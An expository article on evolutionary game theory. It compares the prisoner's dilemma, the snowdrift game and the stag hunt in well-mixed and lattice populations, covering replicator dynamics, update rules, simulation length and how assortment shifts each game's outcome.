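# Cooperation on a lattice: when spatial structure helps and when it hurts in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt

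## The three games and their outcomes in a well-mixed population

Evolutionary game theory studies how a behaviour spreads or dies out when its success depends on what others in the population do. Much of the field deals with cooperation, meaning acts that benefit someone else but require some sacrifice from the actor, and with defectors, who take such benefits and give nothing back. Many models place individuals on a lattice, a regular grid of sites like the squares of a chessboard, where each interacts only with its neighbours. Whether the lattice helps or hurts cooperation depends on the game. Cooperators can survive on it in the prisoner's dilemma, where they would otherwise die out, but Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that in the snowdrift game it often leaves fewer cooperators than there would be without it.

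To say that spatial structure rescues or reduces cooperation, we need a baseline for comparison. The usual one is the share of cooperators reached in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This well-mixed baseline depends on the game. Defection takes over in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation and defection coexist in the snowdrift game, and the outcome of the stag hunt depends on how many cooperators there were at the start.

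### Three stories, four payoffs

All three games have two players, who each either cooperate or defect, and four payoffs describe each game completely. Both players get R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. In evolutionary models, a payoff represents reproductive success or, where behaviour spreads by learning, how likely others are to copy the individual who earned it. The theory therefore applies even to players that don't reason about the game.

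The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by incriminating the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. Biologists usually write it as a gift in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0. A defector avoids the cost c whatever the opponent does, so defecting is always the better choice.

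In the snowdrift game, a blizzard traps two drivers on either side of a drift. Clearing the road takes labour worth c, and getting home is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, they split the work. If only one shovels, that driver does all the work and both still get home. If neither shovels, both stay stuck. Since b > c, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, shovelling if the other refuses and staying in the car if the other shovels. Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, gives a bacterial example. *Staphylococci* secrete an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Making the enzyme takes resources, and it also protects nearby cells, so a bacterium among producers gains by making less, while one with no producers nearby must make its own to survive.

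The snowdrift game is also known as chicken or hawk–dove. In hawk–dove, two animals contest a resource worth s. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by i, with i > s. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) shows that this is the snowdrift game with b = (s + i)/2 and c = s, where doves are the cooperators.

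The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can desert and catch a hare alone. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* assigns a value of 10 to a stag, which the hunters share, and 3 to a hare, so R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3. A hunter whose companion stays has no reason to desert, because half a stag is worth more than a hare. But a hunter whose companion deserts gets nothing by staying, so each player's best choice is to do the same as the other.

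| Payoff to a player who… | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates with a cooperator | b − c | b − c/2 | R |
| cooperates against a defector | −c | b − c | S |
| defects against a cooperator | b | b | T |
| defects against a defector | 0 | 0 | P |
| Ranking | T > R > P > S | T > R > S > P | R > T ≥ P > S |

The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game differ only in the order of S and P, which can be hard to establish in nature. Sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predator to inspect it, are a standard example of the prisoner's dilemma. According to Hauert's chapter, experiments confirmed the ranking of three of their four payoffs but had not yet established where P, the payoff for mutual defection, ranks, so the fish could be playing either game.

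The snowdrift game also turns into the prisoner's dilemma when the work is hard enough to raise c above b, as long as c stays below 2b (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*). A lone shoveller then suffers a net loss. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, call this case the blizzard game.

### The plane of T and S

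The four payoffs can be reduced to two, T and S, by subtracting P from each and dividing by R − P, which sets R = 1 and P = 0. In a well-mixed population this changes nothing of substance because, as Hauert (2003) points out in *2×2 games*, only payoff differences matter there. Lattice models need more care. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) observe in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that under some rules for changing strategy, adding a constant to the payoffs or rescaling them alters how strongly payoffs influence who copies whom.

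For the prisoner's dilemma, the rescaling gives T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c). These simplify to T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r = c/(b − c) is the cost divided by the net benefit of mutual cooperation. For the snowdrift game, dividing by b − c/2 gives T = 1 + ρ and S = 1 − ρ, where ρ = c/(2b − c).

Every game is now a point in a plane, with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical. Roca and colleagues study the region with T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, which splits into four unit squares. The prisoner's dilemma fills the lower right (T > 1, S < 0), the snowdrift game the upper right (T > 1, S > 0) and the stag hunt the lower left (T < 1, S < 0). The upper left (T < 1, S > 0) is the harmony game, in which cooperating is always best, so there is no dilemma. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, divides the whole plane into twelve games by the ranking of their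 payoffs but finds only four kinds of well-mixed outcome, one for each quadrant around T = 1, S = 0.

A model with a single cost ratio covers only one line in its game's square. The b-and-c prisoner's dilemmas all satisfy S + T = 1, and the b-and-c snowdrift games all satisfy S + T = 2. Results along either line may not hold in the rest of the square. The "weak" prisoner's dilemma that Martin Nowak and Robert May put on a lattice in 1992 has S at or very near 0. In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) stress that this is the boundary with the snowdrift game and not a typical prisoner's dilemma.

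### Three cost ratios under one letter

Papers on these games measure cost in at least three ways, often with the letter r for all of them. Writing u for the plain ratio c/b, the conversions are:

| Ratio | From u | Back to u | b = 6, c = 1 | b = 3, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = c/b | u | u | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| r = c/(b − c) | u/(1 − u) | r/(1 + r) | 0.2 | 2 |
| ρ = c/(2b − c) | u/(2 − u) | 2ρ/(1 + ρ) | 0.091 | 0.5 |

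As c rises from 0 to b, u and ρ both rise from 0 to 1, while r grows without limit. The right ratio depends on how an author has rescaled the payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma, Fu and colleagues set R = 1, S = 0 and P = u, so they are right to use c/b. A threshold of 0.15 on their scale corresponds to an r of about 0.18.

Hauert's tutorial on structured populations gives r as "c / b", but the payoffs it lists, T = 1 + r and S = −r, require r = c/(b − c). The difference is negligible for small costs, but at c = b/2 the correct value is 1 and the tutorial's formula gives 0.5. The same page has a similar error for hawk–dove, where it gives 2s/(s + i) and the rescaled payoffs require s/i. For the snowdrift game, *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* divides all payoffs by b and writes ρ for c/b. This is internally consistent, but a ρ of 0.667 in that paper describes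 the same game as a ρ of 0.5 in the table.

### The replicator equation and the mixed point

The standard model of a well-mixed population is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of cooperators. Anyone's next partner is then a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors are

f_C = x + (1 − x)S and f_D = xT.

The equation makes the share of cooperators grow in proportion to their lead over the population average, which is xf_C + (1 − x)f_D. Substituting that average gives

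dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) explains that the same equation follows whether individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff or imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) lists the equation's assumptions: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutations, and change in direct proportion to payoff differences. Putting the population on a lattice removes the assumption of random meetings.

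The factor x(1 − x) vanishes when one strategy is absent, since nobody can copy or inherit what no longer exists. In between, the direction of change depends only on the payoff difference,

f_C − f_D = S − (S + T − 1)x.

This is a straight line. At x = 0 its height is S, the payoff lead of a lone cooperator among defectors. At x = 1 its height is 1 − T, which is negative if a lone defector among cooperators does better than they do. Where the line crosses zero, both strategies earn the same and the population can stand still. Solving for x gives the mixed point

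x_e = S/(S + T − 1).

*Well-mixed populations* (Hauert, 2004) gives this in unscaled payoffs as (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). It equals 0.6 for the stag hunt example above.

In the prisoner's dilemma the line lies below zero at both ends, so it never crosses zero and there is no mixed point. The formula then gives a value below 0 or above 1, or is undefined in the b-and-c version, where S + T − 1 = 0. With b = 6 and c = 1, the raw payoffs are R = 5, S = −1, T = 6 and P = 0, and dividing by 5 gives T = 1.2, S = −0.2 and r = 0.2. Cooperators earn 0.2 less than defectors whatever the share of cooperators, and the equation reduces to dx/dt = −0.2x(1 − x). A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 50% after about 23 units of time and to 1% after another 23. The share of cooperators goes to 0 from any start that includes some defectors.

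In the snowdrift game, cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare and less when they are common, so the population returns to the mixed point after any disturbance. With T = 1 + ρ and S = 1 − ρ, the denominator of x_e is 1, so x_e = 1 − ρ. For b = 3 and c = 2, the rescaled payoffs are T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, and ρ = 0.5. At a cooperator share of 0.2, cooperators earn 0.6 and defectors 0.3, so cooperation spreads. At 0.8, cooperators earn 0.9 and defectors 1.2, so cooperation declines. The population settles at 0.5, where the average payoff is 0.75. Everyone would earn 1 under full cooperation, so this game is also a social dilemma.

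In the stag hunt, the line slopes the other way, rising from below zero to above it. The mixed point x_e is therefore unstable and acts as a threshold. A population that starts with a larger share of cooperators ends in full cooperation, and one that starts with a smaller share ends in full defection. For S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a game that Roca and colleagues also ran on a lattice, the payoff difference is x − 0.65, so the threshold is 0.65. From a starting share of 0.5, cooperators earn 0.175 against 0.325 for defectors and die out. From 0.7, they earn 0.505 against 0.455 and take over.

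### Risk dominance

Full cooperation and full defection are both stable in the stag hunt, and everyone prefers full cooperation. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a second way to compare the two, for a player who cannot predict the opponent. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. Against such an opponent, cooperation averages (1 + S)/2 and defection T/2, so cooperation is risk-dominant when 1 + S > T. Traulsen and Hauert give an equivalent condition for a population, that the risk-dominant strategy takes over from the larger range of starting shares. Cooperation meets this condition when the threshold share of cooperators above which it takes over is less than one half.

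With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, 1 + S is 0.35, well below T, so defection is risk-dominant, as a threshold of 0.65 already implies. The condition is worth checking for each game because some sources describe risk dominance more loosely. The review by Roca and colleagues uses the payoffs R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2 as an example of risk-dominant defection, but R + S and T + P are both 7, so neither strategy is risk-dominant in that game.

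Risk dominance matters more when the dynamics include chance. The replicator equation is deterministic, so the starting share determines the outcome. In a finite population where individuals occasionally switch strategy by mistake, a rare run of mistakes can carry the population across the threshold in either direction. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) states the standard result that, when such errors are rare, the only state that persists in the long run is the one in which everybody plays the risk-dominant strategy.

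The long-run outcome of the stag hunt also depends on how players meet. In the work that Roca and colleagues review, Kandori and co-workers obtained the risk-dominant outcome when everyone plays everyone before strategies change. Robson and Vega-Redondo instead had each player meet a single random partner before strategies change, and the population settled on the outcome with the highest payoff for everyone. Miękisz later found that the outcome also depends on population size and how frequent mistakes are. The stag hunt therefore has no single well-mixed outcome, and a claim that a lattice raises cooperation in it means little without the starting share of cooperators and the well-mixed model used for comparison.

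### How far a structure could move each outcome

The baseline level of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is 0, so no population structure can lower it. Doebeli and Hauert conclude that any extension of the game in which cooperators survive counts as promoting cooperation. A lattice that put cooperators at a further disadvantage would leave zero cooperators, the same result as a lattice with no effect, so the game can be used to detect only benefits. Most early studies of spatial games used the prisoner's dilemma, as Roca and colleagues note, and the general belief that spatial structure favours cooperation developed around the only one of the three games in which harm could not be detected.

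In the snowdrift game, a lattice can raise or lower cooperation from the well-mixed baseline of 1 − ρ, but the maximum possible increase and decrease usually differ. At ρ = 0.1 the baseline is 0.9, so a lattice can raise cooperation by at most 0.1 but lower it by up to 0.9. At ρ = 0.9 these limits are reversed. The same increase is therefore a much larger share of what is possible at ρ = 0.1 than at ρ = 0.9, and a curve of cooperation against ρ has to be compared with the line 1 − ρ.

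In the stag hunt, a structure matters if it changes the population's end state. Simulations often start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. From that start, a well-mixed population reaches full cooperation exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant, which is true in half of the stag hunt square. In the example with a threshold of 0.65, it reaches full defection. A structure that lowered the threshold to 0.55 would not change that result, but one that lowered it to 0.45 would lead to full cooperation.

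## What a lattice model is, and what counts as raising or lowering cooperation

The replicator equation needs only T, S and, in the stag hunt, a starting share of cooperators. Anyone who builds a lattice model also has to decide who counts as a neighbour, how individuals change strategy, and whether they all do so at once. Authors make these choices differently and compare their results with different baselines, so the claim that a lattice promotes cooperation can mean different things in different papers.

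### One time step

Every site of the lattice holds one individual, which stays there and either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Modellers usually join the right edge of the lattice to the left and the top to the bottom (periodic edges), so that everyone has the same number of neighbours.

On a square grid, an individual has four neighbours if only the orthogonal sites count (the von Neumann neighbourhood) and eight if the diagonal sites count too (the Moore neighbourhood). On a triangular grid, each individual has six. The neighbourhood also limits how fast a strategy can spread. A strategy can reach the next site on a diagonal in one step with eight neighbours, but needs two steps with four.

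In each time step, individuals play the game once with each of their k neighbours and add up the payoffs. If m neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns m + (k − m)S and a defector earns mT. Everyone then keeps or changes strategy according to an update rule, and all payoffs reset to zero before the next step. When individuals imitate, a site's next strategy depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on the neighbours' own neighbours. Hauert counts 13 sites that influence a site's next state when k = 4, and 25 when k = 8. Two strategies can be arranged on 25 sites in about 34 million ways, so most results about lattices come from simulations.

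Under synchronous updating, all individuals play and then all update at once, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. Under asynchronous updating, the program picks one individual at random, calculates its payoff and its neighbours' payoffs, and updates only that individual. This suits populations in which reproduction or imitation can happen at any time. In a population of N, one asynchronous time step consists of N such updates, so each individual is updated once per step on average.

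### The update rules

Write π_i for the payoff of the individual who may change and π_j for the payoff of a neighbour.

Under the replicator rule, individual i picks one neighbour j at random. If j earned more, i copies it with probability

(π_j − π_i)/Φ, where Φ = k[max(1, T) − min(0, S)].

Otherwise i keeps its strategy. No payoff difference can exceed Φ, so the probability never exceeds 1. Because this kind of imitation leads to the replicator equation in a well-mixed population, Roca and colleagues argue in their review that only the replicator rule shows what a lattice does to the standard dynamics. With any other rule, the modeller has changed the update rule as well as adding the lattice. The change of rule is easy to overlook because it generally doesn't affect the outcome in a well-mixed population.

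In a common variant, all the neighbours compete for the site together. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive models, describes this as a competition to place offspring there. Each neighbour that earned more than the occupant has a chance w of success, proportional to its lead. The occupant survives with probability (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − w_k). If it does not survive, one neighbour takes the site, with odds proportional to the w's.

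Best-neighbour imitation involves no chance at all: i copies the highest earner among its neighbours if that neighbour earned more than i did.

Under the Moran rule, also known as the death–birth rule, i draws one individual from a pool made up of its neighbours and itself, and adopts that individual's strategy. The probability of drawing j is

(π_j − Ψ)/Σ(π_m − Ψ), where Ψ = k min(0, S)

and the sum runs over the whole pool. Subtracting Ψ keeps the probabilities from going negative. Here an individual sometimes copies a neighbour that did worse than itself.

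The same can happen under the Fermi rule. Individual i picks a neighbour at random, as in the replicator rule, and copies it with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(π_j − π_i)]).

The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss, and at high β individuals almost always copy a better performer and almost never a worse one. Payoffs are summed over neighbours, so moving from four neighbours to eight at the same β also tends to strengthen selection by enlarging payoff differences. Of the rules described here, only the Fermi rule is affected by rescaling the payoffs, and only the Moran rule is affected by adding a constant to them.

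Under best response, individual i chooses the strategy with the higher payoff against its neighbours' current strategies, rather than copying a neighbour. It cooperates if m + (k − m)S > mT, which is the condition for cooperators to do better in a well-mixed population, with the local share of cooperators m/k in place of x. In the snowdrift game, i therefore cooperates whenever m/k is below 1 − ρ. Unlike imitation, best response can bring back a strategy that has died out. It also creates an artefact under synchronous updating. If everyone in a snowdrift game defects, everyone's best response is to cooperate, and once they have all switched, everyone's best response is to defect again. Sysi-Aho and colleagues (2005), in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, avoided this by letting each individual revise its strategy only with a probability p below 1. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009),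 in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, used p = 0.1 and got virtually identical results with p = 0.01 and with asynchronous updating.

These rules can give opposite instructions to the same individual. Take the snowdrift game with ρ = 0.5, so T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, on a lattice with k = 4. A cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones, and earns 2.5. The cooperating neighbour earns 3, and the defectors earn 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The chance that this cooperator becomes a defector at its next update is:

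| Update rule | Chance of switching to defection |
|---|---|
| Replicator rule | 0.08 |
| Replicator variant, all neighbours competing | 0.31 |
| Best-neighbour imitation | 1 |
| Moran rule | 0.58 |
| Fermi rule, β = 10 | 0.25 |
| Fermi rule, β close to 0 | 0.375 |
| Best response | 0 |

The defector earns 4.5 because three of its neighbours cooperate. The cooperator that copies it has three defecting neighbours and would earn only 1.5 by defecting, so under best response it keeps cooperating.

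### Choosing the comparison

In their paper on best response, Roca and colleagues ask what it means for a population's structure to promote cooperation. The claim could concern a single line of games, an average over one game's square in the T–S plane, or the whole plane. Increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. In the well-mixed baseline, cooperation averages 0.5 over the snowdrift square. Roca and colleagues found the same average under best response on a lattice with k = 8, although cooperation was higher than the baseline in some games and lower in others.

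A comparison with the well-mixed baseline also combines the effect of having a few fixed partners with the effect of arranging those partners in space. To separate the two, modellers run the same game on a random network where everyone has the same number of partners, k, as on the lattice, but links can join any two individuals. Hauert's 2002 survey lacked this control, and Roca and colleagues count this omission among its main shortcomings.

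*The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes* (Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, 2001) was an early study to use the control. It simulated 256 agents playing prisoner's dilemmas of four moves each. Each player scored 3 per move for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Unlike the individuals in the models above, these agents could react to a partner's previous move, and they made occasional mistakes when they copied the most successful agent they had met.

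Agents who drew new partners at random in every period averaged a payoff of 1.09 per move. Agents on a 16 × 16 lattice, with four permanent neighbours each, averaged 2.56. But agents with permanent partners chosen at random averaged 2.58, so the lattice's geometry made no measurable difference. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gain to "context preservation", meaning that agents whose strategies have spread by copying keep meeting one another. When each partner was replaced by a random stranger with probability 0.5 in every period, the average fell to 1.26.

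This experiment could not test the effect of clustering, an important feature of many spatial arrangements, because a square lattice with k = 4 has none. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of the same individual are also neighbours of each other. With four neighbours it is 0, since no two of the sites to the north, east, south and west are orthogonally adjacent. On the triangular lattice, the six neighbours form a ring in which each touches the next, so 6 of the 15 possible pairs are adjacent and the coefficient is 0.4. On the square lattice with eight neighbours, 12 of the 28 pairs are adjacent, which gives 3/7, or about 0.43. In a large random network with the same k, the coefficient is close to 0.

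Roca and colleagues found large differences between lattices and random networks only at k = 6 and k = 8, and concluded that geometry matters because of clustering. The two structures can still differ at k = 4. In *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, a study of games whose payoffs change periodically, cooperators do better on a square lattice than on a random network at k = 4 in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

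Theoretical papers often use the fixation probability instead of the share of cooperators. This is the probability that a single cooperator placed among defectors will take over the whole population. It would be 1/N in a population of N if payoffs had no influence. *Public goods games on any population structure* follows the usual convention that selection favours cooperation if the fixation probability is above 1/N. In a population of 10,000, a lone cooperator with a 0.0002 chance of taking over therefore counts as favoured, although it fails 9,998 times out of 10,000. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* explains that starting from one cooperator makes sense when mutations are so rare that the population becomes uniform before the next one appears.

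The two measures can give opposite results even without a lattice. In a finite population playing the snowdrift game, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies. Antal and Scheuring calculated in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. The review by Roca and colleagues includes a snowdrift game whose mixed point is about 0.19. From almost any start, the population ends in full defection, but when payoffs reflect many encounters, it first spends an extremely long time near 19% cooperators. In that case, a simulation of ordinary length shows about 19% cooperators, even though their fixation probability is so low that they almost never take over.

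### The share of cooperators and the average payoff

Cooperation interests people largely because it leaves a population better off. In the b-and-c prisoner's dilemma with rescaled payoffs, the average payoff per player per interaction equals the share of cooperators, however they are arranged, because two cooperators earn 2 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn T + S = 1, and two defectors earn 0.

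The b-and-c snowdrift game is different because T + S = 2. A cooperator and a defector together earn as much as two cooperators, since the road opens at a total cost of c whether one driver shovels or both do. Only pairs of defectors earn less, so the average payoff per interaction is 1 minus the frequency of defector pairs.

At ρ = 0.5, the well-mixed population of 50% cooperators earns only 0.75 per interaction on average, because a quarter of its interactions are between two defectors. If the same cooperators and defectors alternate in a checkerboard on a lattice with k = 4, no defector has a defecting neighbour. Defectors then earn 1.5 per interaction and cooperators 0.5, so the population averages 1, as much as under full cooperation. If the cooperators instead occupied one half of a large lattice and the defectors the other, nearly half of all interactions would be between defectors,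 and the average would be close to 0.5.

A lattice could lower cooperation and still raise the average payoff. If one in five cooperators on the checkerboard becomes a defector, the share of cooperators falls to 40%, below the well-mixed baseline, but the average payoff is 0.8, above the well-mixed 0.75. The advantage also depends on the neighbourhood. With k = 8, each defector on a checkerboard has four defecting neighbours on its diagonals, and the average payoff is 0.75, the same as in a well-mixed population.

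Checkerboards can form through individuals' own choices. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, ran this game on a square lattice with k = 4, T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. Individuals mostly chose the better reply to their neighbours but sometimes made mistakes. From a random start, patches of checkerboard formed, some with cooperators on the white squares and others with cooperators on the black, and grew until one pattern covered the lattice. Szabó and Szolnoki also found that, for k = 4, full cooperation gives the highest total payoff if T + S < 2, and a checkerboard does if T + S > 2. In the b-and-c snowdrift games, T + S = 2, so both arrangements give the same total payoff.

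Average payoff and cooperation can also diverge for a reason unrelated to space. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, show that rewards and punishments can produce high cooperation while lowering a population's total payoff, because whoever provides them gives up some payoff. The lattice models here include no such losses, so any gap between the two measures comes from the payoffs of the game and the arrangement of the players. Most of these studies report only the share of cooperators, and a finding that a lattice reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game does not by itself show that it lowers average payoff.

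### How long a simulation has to run

A simulation that stops too early can give misleading results, even with an agreed measure and comparison. Hauert's 2002 survey covered a wide range of T and S on a lattice of 51 × 51 sites. He let each population develop for 24 generations, averaged the share of cooperators over another 24, and repeated this ten times per game, from starting shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

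He deliberately kept the runs short. A strategy needs at least about 25 generations to spread across a lattice of this size, so for the first 24 a population behaves as if the lattice were infinite, and its results should hold for lattices of any size. Hauert cautioned that populations can take an extremely long time to settle near the boundary between full cooperation and full defection, especially under update rules that involve chance, and that short runs then overstate the share of the rarer strategy.

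Roca and colleagues reject the argument for short runs. They found that populations of this size take well over 1,000 steps to settle. In stag hunts near the boundary, small clusters of cooperators may grow slowly until they fill the lattice, and researchers can observe that outcome only if they let the clusters reach the edges and wrap around. Lattice size matters mainly because a larger lattice is more likely to contain a favourable cluster at the start. They argue that researchers should measure this effect by running larger lattices, since stopping early only adds an error of unknown size.

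Their reply is convincing for the rules that involve chance. Hauert's averages come from generations 25 to 48, when a strategy can already have crossed a lattice where each site has eight neighbours, so his design did not fully avoid the edges either. Even without a lattice, 24 generations can be too few. Under the replicator rule, a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma with r = 0.2 that starts with 80% cooperators still has about 11% cooperators after 24 steps and is still falling towards 0. Best-neighbour imitation settles much faster, so the objection matters less for Hauert's results under that rule.

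In their own study, Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals for 10,000 time steps and averaged the share of cooperators over the last tenth of each run, unless one strategy had already taken over. They covered their part of the T–S plane in steps of 0.05, a grid of 41 × 41 games, and ran each game 100 times, for a total of 168,100 runs per combination of network, update rule and starting share. Most runs began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. The networks were lattices with k = 4, 6 and 8 and random networks with the same k.

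In their later work on best response, Roca and colleagues applied their advice about lattice size. In some stag hunts with k = 8 and a starting share of one third, a number of runs stopped with cooperators and defectors side by side, which does not happen in the well-mixed game. When they repeated one of these games on larger and larger lattices, the proportion of runs that stopped this way became negligible.

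## Assortment and how it shifts the outcome of each game

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. On a lattice, their chances may differ, because strategies spread only to adjacent sites and players with the same strategy can end up next to each other. Biologists use the term "assortment" for this bias in who meets whom. Cooperators gain in all three games when they meet each other more often than they would by chance, which makes it harder to explain why a lattice can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game.

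### Adding assortment to the payoffs

Assortment, a, is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates minus the probability that a defector's neighbour does. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, these probabilities are a + (1 − a)x and (1 − a)x. At a = 0 both equal x, as in a well-mixed population, and at a = 1 everyone meets only their own type. On a checkerboard with k = 4, everyone meets only the opposite type, so a = −1. With k = 8, half of everyone's neighbours cooperate, so a = 0.

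Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, trace this model to a 1979 paper by Alan Grafen on hawk–dove contests between relatives. In Grafen's version, an individual meets its own type with probability a and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The average payoffs become

f_C = a + (1 − a)[x + (1 − x)S] and f_D = (1 − a)xT.

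Setting them equal and solving for x gives the new mixed point,

x* = [S + a(1 − S)] / [(1 − a)(S + T − 1)].

Assortment moves the mixed point from x_e to x_e + a/[(1 − a)(S + T − 1)]. In the b-and-c snowdrift games, S + T − 1 = 1, so assortment adds a/(1 − a) to the share of cooperators at every cost ratio, until the share reaches 1. In the stag hunt, S + T − 1 is negative, so positive assortment lowers the threshold.

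| Assortment a | Snowdrift game, ρ = 0.5: final share | Stag hunt, S = −0.65, T = 0.65: threshold share | Prisoner's dilemma, r = 0.2: final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |

A stag hunt population that starts with equal numbers of both types ends in full cooperation once a exceeds about 0.13.

The b-and-c prisoner's dilemma has no mixed point, because S + T − 1 = 0. In unscaled payoffs, a cooperator loses c in every encounter, and both types receive b from each cooperator they meet. Cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet a cooperator, by a, so their average payoff minus that of defectors is ab − c at any share of cooperators. Cooperation therefore takes over if a > c/b and dies out if a < c/b. With b = 6 and c = 1, the critical value of a is 0.167.

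This condition is Hamilton's rule, with a in place of relatedness. Under the rule, helping spreads if the benefit multiplied by the relatedness between helper and recipient exceeds the cost. This simple form of the rule requires a fixed cost and a fixed benefit, which the snowdrift game lacks. A driver who starts shovelling beside an idle partner gains b − c and gives the partner b. If the partner is already shovelling, the driver loses c/2 and gives the partner c/2. Grafen (2007), applying Hamilton's approach to a network, notes that weak selection does not always remove this difficulty.

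Other prisoner's dilemmas can have a mixed equilibrium under assortment. Cooperators can invade a population of defectors if a > −S/(1 − S), and can keep defectors out if a > (T − 1)/T. For T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, these thresholds are 0.167 and 0.333. Between them the two types coexist, as in a snowdrift game, with 44% cooperators at a = 0.25. For T = 1.2 and S = −0.5, the thresholds are 0.333 and 0.167, and between them the starting share of cooperators decides the outcome, as in a stag hunt.

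Assortment in effect changes the game. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) represents this as a new payoff matrix for a well-mixed population. In rescaled payoffs, S becomes S + a(1 − S) and T becomes (1 − a)T. On the T–S plane, positive assortment moves every game a fraction a of the way towards T = 0, S = 1, the upper left corner of the harmony square, while negative assortment moves it directly away from that corner.

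Cooney and colleagues proved that positive assortment also helps cooperators in finite populations, with any intensity of selection. The result requires only that each player prefers a cooperating partner to a defecting one, whichever strategy the player uses. All three games meet this condition. More assortment improves cooperators' prospects whatever their share of the population, and raises a single cooperator's chance of taking over relative to a single defector's.

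A lattice that lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game must therefore either produce negative assortment or have some other effect that reduces cooperation by more than positive assortment raises it.

### Assortment that the game itself produces

The formula treats a as given, which is reasonable when something outside the game determines who meets whom. For example, Cooney and colleagues describe young animals that have a fixed proportion a of their interactions with nest-mates. On a lattice, a depends on where cooperators and defectors end up, so it changes with the game, the update rule and the share of cooperators.

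Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, measured who met whom on a lattice with k = 8. Individuals played in groups of five instead of pairs, each with four of its neighbours chosen at random. Cooperators contributed to a benefit shared by the whole group, and each further contribution was worth a fraction w of the one before. He chose three versions in which a well-mixed population would settle at 50% cooperators.

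With w = 0, a single cooperator provided a group's full benefit. Cooperators fell to about a third of the population, and groups were more evenly mixed than chance would produce, which indicates negative assortment. With w = 0.8, additional cooperators still added to the benefit, assortment was positive, and cooperators took over most of the lattice.

The result for w = 0.5 is the most informative. Assortment was clearly positive, so the formula for pairs would predict a larger share of cooperators, but the share hardly changed. The formula doesn't strictly apply here because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a single number cannot describe assortment in groups whose benefits do not simply add up. Still, the result suggests that something on the lattice was cancelling the advantage that assortment gives cooperators.

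Negative assortment also appears in games between pairs. Buesser and Tomassini (2012), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks*, placed individuals at random on a plane, linked those within a set distance, and compared how often neighbours shared a strategy with how often they would by chance. Under the replicator rule, neighbours used different strategies more often than expected by chance only in the snowdrift game. For some stag hunt payoffs, they shared a strategy more often than expected. These networks were not lattices, and individuals had different numbers of neighbours, so the findings show only that the snowdrift game can produce negative assortment in space.

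A second limitation is that the formula assumes the population settles when cooperators and defectors earn the same on average. That is right if anyone can copy anyone, but on a lattice the share of cooperators changes only when a player copies a neighbour with a different strategy.

For example, cooperators might fill 50 adjacent columns of a 100 × 100 lattice with k = 4, with defectors filling the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 1, T = 2 and S = −1. Assortment is 0.98, far above the critical c/b of 0.5, and cooperators earn an average of 0.98 per interaction against 0.02 for defectors. The formula therefore predicts that cooperators take over. But a cooperator on the border earns 3 − 1 = 2 in total, and the defector facing it also earns 2, so under the replicator rule neither copies the other and the pattern never changes. Cooperators in the interior earn 4 each, but all their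 neighbours already cooperate, so no defector can copy them.

### Competition between neighbours

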